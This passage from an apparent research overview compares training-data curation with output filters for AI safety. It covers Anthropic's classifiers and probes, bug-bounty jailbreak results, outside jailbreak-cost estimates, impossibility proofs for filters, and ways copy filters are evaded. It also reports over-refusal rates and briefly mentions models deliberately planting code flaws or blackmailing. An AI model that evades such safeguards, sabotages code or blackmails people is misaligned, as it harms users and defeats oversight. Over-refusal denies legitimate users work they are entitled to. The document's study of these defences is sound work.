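Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants *a* and *b* were similar across model sizes and families, including Qwen and Llama. A developer could therefore use a small model to estimate how widely a trait is likely to spread in a larger one, provided they know how strongly the larger one will learn it. The relationship can change if the developer fine-tunes only some of a model's layers. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers reduced the spread.

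In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning without training the target model. Their system uses a language model to inspect a dataset of 1,000 examples and rate how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehaviour. It combines these ratings with how common each kind of failure is and how the target model behaves before fine-tuning. Given one case where a failure appeared and one where it didn't, the system assigned the higher risk to the right case about 80% of the time. Leading language models predicting unaided were right 48% to 65% of the time. The system also beat language models that were shown how weaker models had behaved after the same training.

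Using the forecasts to filter training data was harder than making them. When Chen and colleagues filtered ordinary conversations this way, models trained on the filtered data usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment. But in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered data increased misbehaviour by 0.09 points and the unfiltered data by 0.13, a difference within the margin of error.

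Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* has gone furthest in tracing predicted effects back to particular examples. It deals with training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before training, the method runs both answers through the model and looks for internal features that are more active in the better ones, since training will probably strengthen those features. Its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

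Goodfire applied the method to Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers used for Olmo 3. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, and training on the dataset made models more likely to do the same. Other pairs taught models to invent web links or to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. In one group, the preferred answers were vivid stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, a behaviour few developers would think to test for.

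Goodfire could prevent the loss of safety while keeping most of the improvement in general performance, but only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics. In the full paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues planted traits such as formality and overconfidence in 5% of the data and then tried to stop a model from learning them. Removing the relevant tokens was less reliable for broad traits than changing the reward or the prompt. Changing the prompt means asking for the trait during training, much as explicitly asking Claude to cheat kept the cheating from leading to sabotage.

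Ai2, which released Olmo, points out that this work depended on access to the individual preference pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipes. Outsiders can't repeat it on most commercial models. Goodfire plans to extend the method to mid-training, but it hasn't shown that it can predict a model's behaviour from a pretraining corpus, which contains far more text and shapes the features the method relies on.

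## How do output filters work, and how well do they hold?

A developer who can't predict everything a model will learn from its data can still check what it writes. An output filter does this while someone is using the model.

The simplest filter is a program that blocks any text containing a term from a list. It takes almost no computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked a text. But a list containing "ricin", a poison from castor beans, would block answers to a nurse asking about symptoms and a reader asking about a Cold War murder. It would also miss a dangerous answer made up of ordinary words. O'Brien and colleagues' word list for training data likewise flagged many harmless documents.

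### From the request to the whole exchange

A classifier can take meaning into account. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's system, which has one classifier for requests and another for answers. Both are language models fine-tuned for the task.

The request classifier runs before the model starts to answer. The system inserts the request into a standard description of the task, and the classifier classifies it by predicting the next token. Its weakness is that it has only the request to go on, not the model's reply. A question about castor beans might lead to gardening advice or to instructions for making ricin.

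Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier checks the model's output as it is produced. After every token, it estimates from the text so far how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that score passes a threshold. Chat products display an answer as the model produces it, so a classifier that ran only on finished answers would either delay every answer or check text that the user had already read.

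The system can't take back a decision to stop, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that score alone was unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the classifier's weights. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one kind of score to the other:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the classifier's score at token *t*, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the prediction that training compares with the correct label for the whole answer. The value of *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

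Sharma and colleagues tried the classifiers on a sample of attacks from their testing programme. With ordinary safety training alone, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. The request classifier reduced this to 2%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%.

Separate classifiers for the request and the answer can still miss something that is clear from the whole exchange. "Two spoonfuls, then leave it overnight" is harmless in a conversation about bread, but a classifier that reads only the answer can't tell what the conversation is about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which scores the request first, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the model writes the answer.

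### Turning a written list into training examples

Training a classifier takes many examples of harmful conversations, which are rare in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues generated them from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that is separate from the constitution describing Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the list allows content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and forbids content about buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

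A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team then translates and paraphrases the examples to produce more of them, and has a model write new attacks based on known types. Finally, the team adds harmless requests collected from contractors. The classifier needs the allowed half of the list to learn where harmless chemistry ends, so that it doesn't block too much. To cover a new risk, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

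Synthetic examples may differ from real conversations. Anthropic built a classifier for harmful prompts about nuclear weapons from a list of warning signs supplied by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On several hundred synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, that would be about 80 harmless ones, few enough that a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could plausibly raise no false alarms.

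In real use, the classifier raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing those events. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

Some requests are hard to classify even with a detailed list. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity work. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as fixing known flaws in code. The other two categories, high-risk and low-risk "dual use", cover requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender. Testing a company's defences by breaking into its network is high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block such requests until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. The classifiers also block many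 low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

An output filter can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers detect a request, Anthropic has the weaker Opus 4.8 answer. A developer can also correct a filter after release without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

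### A cheap check, then a stronger one

Running an exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A lightweight first check screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger second check. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers the second, so the developer can set a low threshold for the first check without annoying users. In a month of real traffic, the first check sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second.

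In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier of the kind that researchers have used to test whether a model recognises toxic text. The probe reads the guarded model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway to write its answer. Its estimate at token *t* is

$$p_t = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\right)\right)$$

*ψ<sub>t−k</sub>* is the list of activations from all the model's layers at the token *k* places before token *t*. The list *w* contains one learned weight for each activation, and *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*ψ<sub>t−k</sub>* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The learned constant *b* shifts this sum up or down. *M*, the number of tokens averaged, was 16, and σ converts the average to a probability between 0 and 1.

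Without averaging, one odd token could stop a harmless answer. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 (a probability of about 2%) and one scores 6 (99.8%). The average is −3.4, or about 3%, so the answer continues. Harmful text tends to score high over many tokens in a row, so the average still rises. Much longer windows worked less well. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that favours recent tokens, because it stores only one number.

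Training the probe is similarly difficult because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the loss at each token in proportion to *e* raised to the power of the averaged score. Tokens with low scores then count for very little, so the probe incurs little penalty for scoring the opening as harmless but a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm.

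The second check is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned as an exchange classifier. The system combines its score with the probe's:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a score of 2 (88%) and the classifier gives −4 (2%), the combined score is −0.7, or about 33%. Depending on the threshold, a very low classifier score can therefore prevent a flag even when the probe score is high.

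On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing, the probe performed almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. One likely reason is that their scores were less alike than those of two language-model classifiers, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. This is plausible, but the recorded exchanges are weak evidence for it because nobody had adapted the attacks in them to evade the probe.

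### How many serious failures testers found

The main danger is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for most questions in a field. Someone without training would need reliable help with many steps, so a method that worked for only one question would be much less useful to them.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for such methods. In Sharma and colleagues' first programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to meet that standard, but the team then found a software error that had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The result is weak evidence about a usable product, because this prototype blocked about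 44% of ordinary traffic. According to Anthropic, testers in a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems on eight questions. They counted a serious failure whenever one method got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per thousand queries |
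|---|---|---|---|
| First generation (separate classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two language-model checks | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system (probe first) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

In four of the first-generation system's failures, the model answered all eight questions. The same happened in one of the exchange classifier's failures. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the other two systems, but outside experts found some for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find.

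The final system failed only once, which is too little data to estimate its failure rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes the first generation's rate. The evidence that reading requests and answers together helps is better. The three systems that do so had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand, less than half the first generation's rate. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through, and the systems guarded different models.

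### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one model but more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Defenses against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, so protection seems to depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

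More recent tests show large differences between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI used the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. These figures reflect all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse. They are also estimates for an attacker with little expertise. For some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

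SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without external safeguards, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers, such as an analysis of which viral mutations might cause a pandemic. The best models tested refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with external safeguards.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's proposed cybersecurity scale, so less severe jailbreaks may still exist.

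### What a filter can't reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the filter, and the developer can no longer fix weaknesses discovered later.

A filter may also be less capable than the model it guards. Developers usually build filters from smaller models to save money, and the guarded model may be able to interpret a conversation that the filter can't. The AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model could be easier to attack if its monitor doesn't improve too. A probe avoids part of this problem because it uses the guarded model's own activations, but it can still misclassify them.

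Harm can also be spread over many answers that each look harmless, and a filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect the combined harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that compare many conversations to find signs of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. These systems can connect only the conversations the company can see, and they may identify a pattern after the user has received some of the answers.

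The defender can benefit when an attacker needs help with many steps of a process. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps aren't independent, because a method that works for one will probably work for the others.

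### A proof that some models can't be filtered

Better engineering can make failures rarer, but it may be impossible to guarantee that a filter catches everything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can catch everything.

Their main theorem concerns filters on requests. The researchers prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there is a model, and a source of harmful requests for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic tools seal a message quickly in a way that takes a long computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The filter fails because only the model has time to do that computation.

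Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. These theorems need weaker assumptions and apply to much more powerful filters. Ball and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, a filter that rewrites requests instead of rejecting them can fail.

The theorem about answers is stronger in one respect, since it holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. For every model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a definition of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that definition, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The researchers acknowledge that a filter can detect danger that a reader can easily see, so the theorem matters only when harm is hard to recognise from the text. It is more relevant to a complex business plan with hidden consequences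 than to clear instructions for making a poison.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model itself. But their theorems prove only that unfilterable models exist. The theorems don't establish whether the models people use are unfilterable or how often a filter would fail in practice, and the researchers concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways.

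The main theorem also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. But Sharma and colleagues' prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model, which made sense because the classifiers had a much narrower task. The theorems also don't cover a filter that can read the model's internal activations. If a model has to do a long computation to understand a harmful request, a probe on those activations might detect the result without repeating the computation, but nobody has proved that it would.

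Ball and colleagues respond to the criticism that their work is artificial by citing a precedent from cryptography. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed too contrived to matter.

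## What does each approach cost, and which risks can it reach?

A safeguard that sometimes fails can still be worth having if it is cheap and rarely interferes with legitimate users. A developer pays for curation mostly once, before training starts, but pays for an output filter with every answer the model writes. Which costs more depends on how much people use the model and how often the developer changes what it wants to block.

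### What it costs to filter a corpus

O'Brien and colleagues report in unusual detail how much compute their biology filter used. Training one of their models took about 31,400 exaFLOPs. The version of the filter that used the most compute, with the classifier in both stages, added 262 exaFLOPs, or 0.83%.

| Step | ExaFLOPs | Share of filtering cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with a language model | 44.5 | 17% |
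| Generating synthetic examples | 133 | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 | 2% |
| Running it on pretraining data | 69.2 | 26% |
| Running it on mid-training data | 7.8 | 3% |

About 70% of this went into building the classifier, and a larger corpus wouldn't necessarily need one that takes more compute to build. The compute needed to run the classifier doesn't depend on the size of the main model, so filtering should take a smaller share of the compute in a larger training run.

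However, counting operations understates how much chip time the filter used. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which are high-end AI chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 that O'Brien and colleagues report for training a model. During filtering, the chips did arithmetic at only about 1% of the rate they reached in training. A better-organised run could probably close much of this gap.

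The larger expense comes when the definition of harm changes. A developer that decides after training that the model shouldn't know about another subject has to filter the corpus again and retrain, or wait for the next model. Tice and colleagues report that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter runs took about 20,000 H100-hours. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open models took 2.1 million. At $2 an hour, that is about $40,000 for the research model and $4.2 million for OpenAI's.

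Adding text takes less compute than removing it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI from the last tenth of base-model training, so a developer can test a new set of documents without retraining the model from scratch.

### What it costs to check every answer

Anthropic's 2025 output filter added an estimated 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from the cost per token on a sample of real requests, assuming an efficient implementation. The filter also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

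Those figures are for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader rules from their earlier testing, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. The rate of wrongful refusals therefore depends heavily on how much the developer wants to block.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared the computing cost and refusal rate of four systems.

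| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model checks | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system (probe first) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the final saving in compute comes from the probe. Suppose that running the stronger classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute. In the system with two language-model checks, the smaller model uses about a third of a unit on every exchange and the stronger one checks about 10% of them, for an average of 0.43 units per exchange. The probe uses almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe screens exchanges first, the stronger classifier checks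 only 5.5% of them, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was.

If the first generation added 23.7%, the final system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the first-generation system in the 2026 comparison used different models from the one in 2025, and the paper doesn't give the overhead as a share of the cost of running the main model.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of requests, while their own version of the first generation refused 0.073%. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. It still refused 500 requests per million, though some of those refusals were presumably justified.

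An average also doesn't show which users get refused. A virologist could run into the filter every day, while someone asking for recipes may never notice it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filter still barred work in virology and toxicology after the August update. But *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright, argues that controls of this kind became the commercial standard because they are fairly cheap and quick to update.

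### When the costs match

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and processing one token in use takes about 2*N*. Suppose data filtering adds a share *f* to the cost of training, and an output filter adds a share *h* to the cost of serving. After the model has processed *T* tokens for users, the two safeguards have cost the same if

$$f \cdot 6ND = h \cdot 2NT \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{3fD}{h}$$

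With *f* = 0.0083 and *D* = 550 billion from O'Brien and colleagues, and *h* = 0.237 from the 2025 filter, *T* is about 58 billion tokens. If a million people each use 2,000 tokens a day, the model reaches that total in about a month. After that, the output filter has used more compute than the data filter.

The figure should be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues measured their 0.83% against the compute they actually used for training, about 8.32*ND*. This exceeds 6*ND* mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. Using 8.32 instead of 6 gives about 80 billion tokens. The newer output filter raises the figure much more. With its overhead of 0.8%, the two approaches use equal compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens, which would take the same million people just over three years.

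If the developer has to retrain the model once because its definition of harm has changed, the break-even point with the 2025 output filter rises from 80 billion tokens to almost 10 trillion, because one extra training run costs about 120 times as much as the data filter. Updating the output filter costs far less than training a new model.

The calculation's 2*N* rule ignores the extra computation that long conversations require. The calculation also ignores that chips usually run less efficiently when generating answers than when training a model. Including both would raise the estimated cost of serving and bring the break-even point forward. The formula also leaves out staff time and payments to people, such as the $95,000 that Anthropic paid outside testers in its first programme. It doesn't count the value lost when a request is refused or when the model never learns useful biology. It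 also assumes that the two safeguards give the same protection, so it can show which is cheaper but not which is better value.

### Two ways to stop a model from copying

Data curation and output filtering can both address the risk of verbatim copying. A model that repeats its training text word for word might reveal a phone number or reproduce a novel. Before training, the developer can remove duplicates, because models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the data. Once the model is in use, a filter can compare each answer with the training data and block any match.

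In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web dataset. Models trained on standard datasets copied over 1% of their unprompted output from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed no more training steps to perform as well or better.

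Deduplication usually improves a model, so developers have good reason to do it even if they aren't worried about copying. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that deduplication takes a lot of computation but generally improved performance, by amounts that varied between languages.

Deduplication works less well on the text that people copy most. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing exact duplicates cut the share that the model memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages that occurred more than about 100 times, it didn't help. The paper suggests that deduplication missed some copies because they didn't fit the definition of a duplicate.

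Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies contribute to memorisation. They added invented 100-token passages and altered versions of them to the training data of four models, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered versions. In the two models they report in detail, an altered version with 10 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half of the tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Overlap in wording affected memorisation much more than overlap in meaning.

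They then searched a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, 3,000 more versions that differed by about 10% of their tokens. If each of those has 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, together they have the effect of another 1,800 exact copies. Many of these repeats are probably in otherwise different documents, such as news stories quoting the same announcement. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that methods that compare whole documents have difficulty removing such passages without losing the useful text around them.

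An output filter has a similar problem with near-copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks whether the model's next token would complete a short sequence from the training data. If so, the model must output a different token. The filter stores the sequences in a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't stored. For 800 gigabytes of training text, the table took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 if it included only sequences that occurred more than once.

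Such a filter takes very little compute to run. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) describes a similar blocklist as needing only as much compute as a simple table lookup, and finds that adding more protected works to the list doesn't increase the harm to ordinary text.

But exact matching is easy to get past. When Ippolito and colleagues blocked exact sequences, the models often produced nearly the same text with a misspelling, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but when the researchers started the function with French variable names, Copilot wrote the rest in the same style and the filter let it through.

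A developer could also block text that is merely close to a training passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats a sequence *s* as part of the training data if some training passage *v* satisfies

$$d(s, v) \le \varepsilon$$

where *d* counts, for instance, how many tokens someone would have to change to turn one into the other. Setting *ε* to zero gives exact matching. A higher value catches misspellings and renamed variables, but it also blocks more innocent text, and a simple table lookup can no longer find the matches.

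Commercial models could still copy books from their training data, even though their developers could have used both deduplication and output matching. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract eleven books still in copyright. Most attempts produced 10% of the book or less, but the researchers extracted almost the whole text of two books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much the developers used either safeguard.

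Using both deduplication and an output filter still makes sense for a hosted model. Deduplication makes copying less frequent, and a matching filter can catch exact copies of passages the model memorised anyway. Both are weaker when the wording varies, though, so a developer can't assume that one will catch what the other misses.

### Which risks each approach can reach

The table compares curation with output filtering for five risks. It has no column for output filters on downloadable models, because anyone who runs the weights can leave the filter out.

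| Risk | Curation, hosted model | Curation, downloadable model | Output filter, hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Works for broad fields, less well for narrow topics | The same, until someone trains the model on the missing text | Blocks most harmful answers, but some jailbreaks succeed |
| Toxic speech | Makes it less likely, but can weaken the model's ability to recognise it | The same, but prompts or further training can bring it back | Catches clear cases, but flags some neutral text |
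| Copying of training text | Deduplication reduces it | The same | Blocks exact copies, but misses many near-copies |
| The model's own conduct | Added examples improve behaviour in some tests | The same, but later training can undo the effect | Can stop harm that is visible in the text |
| Facts the user supplies | Little or no protection | Little or no protection | Can block the request or the answer |

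O'Brien and colleagues suggest why curation works better for technical knowledge than for toxic speech. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so removing some documents doesn't remove the tendency. They also tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose developers had filtered out harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour still worked on them. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though it fits the results so far.

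Both approaches have difficulty with misbehaviour by the model itself. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a developer could extend their filters to misaligned behaviour by editing the written rules, but they tested the filters only on weapons. A filter might detect a blackmail threat in an email the model wrote. It would have much more trouble detecting a subtle flaw the model deliberately put in a program, because the flaw could look accidental.

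A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, and this weakness can be useful to a company that hosts its model. In a summary of their work, O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a database of sensitive research, and everyone else the same model without the database. The company would then need only one model, but this wouldn't stop anyone from pasting in a dangerous document of their own.

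### What developers combine

Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, particularly hazardous biology, and trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. It also fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI warns that companies building on the models may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products.

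The model card has one sentence on the data filter, which states that OpenAI reused its filters from GPT-4o. It doesn't give a threshold or the amount of text removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it drew from several biology datasets. Halving the text may not have kept the model from learning many facts. According to the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured in small models, a model about 1.8 times larger could still learn facts that had become half as common.

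The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a 501-billion-parameter model, the first open model from the company Reflection. Reflection removed duplicates from the pretraining data to limit memorisation, and also removed sexual content and sensitive personal information. It left filters for specific harms to future models, so this model's protection against weapons questions depends mainly on post-training. The report doesn't give the amount of text the safety filters removed.

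In Reflection's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The remaining 18.5% isn't comparable to the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's filter, because Reflection's test concentrates on sensitive subjects and Anthropic measured ordinary traffic. Still, the result suggests that a model without a separate filter can also inconvenience legitimate users. In an early experiment, Reflection nearly halved these unnecessary refusals by increasing the size of the model it used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, but performance on harmful requests became slightly worse.

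Anthropic relies on output classifiers instead of data filtering for weapons risks. It has published enough for outsiders to estimate how much the classifiers add to computing costs and refusals, but outsiders can't make the same estimate for the filtering it rejected.

Some open projects disclose much more about ordinary data cleaning. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that removing exact duplicates cut its corpus by about 17%, to 40.21 billion documents, before a search for near-duplicates across 99 web crawls. O'Brien and colleagues attribute private companies' secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.
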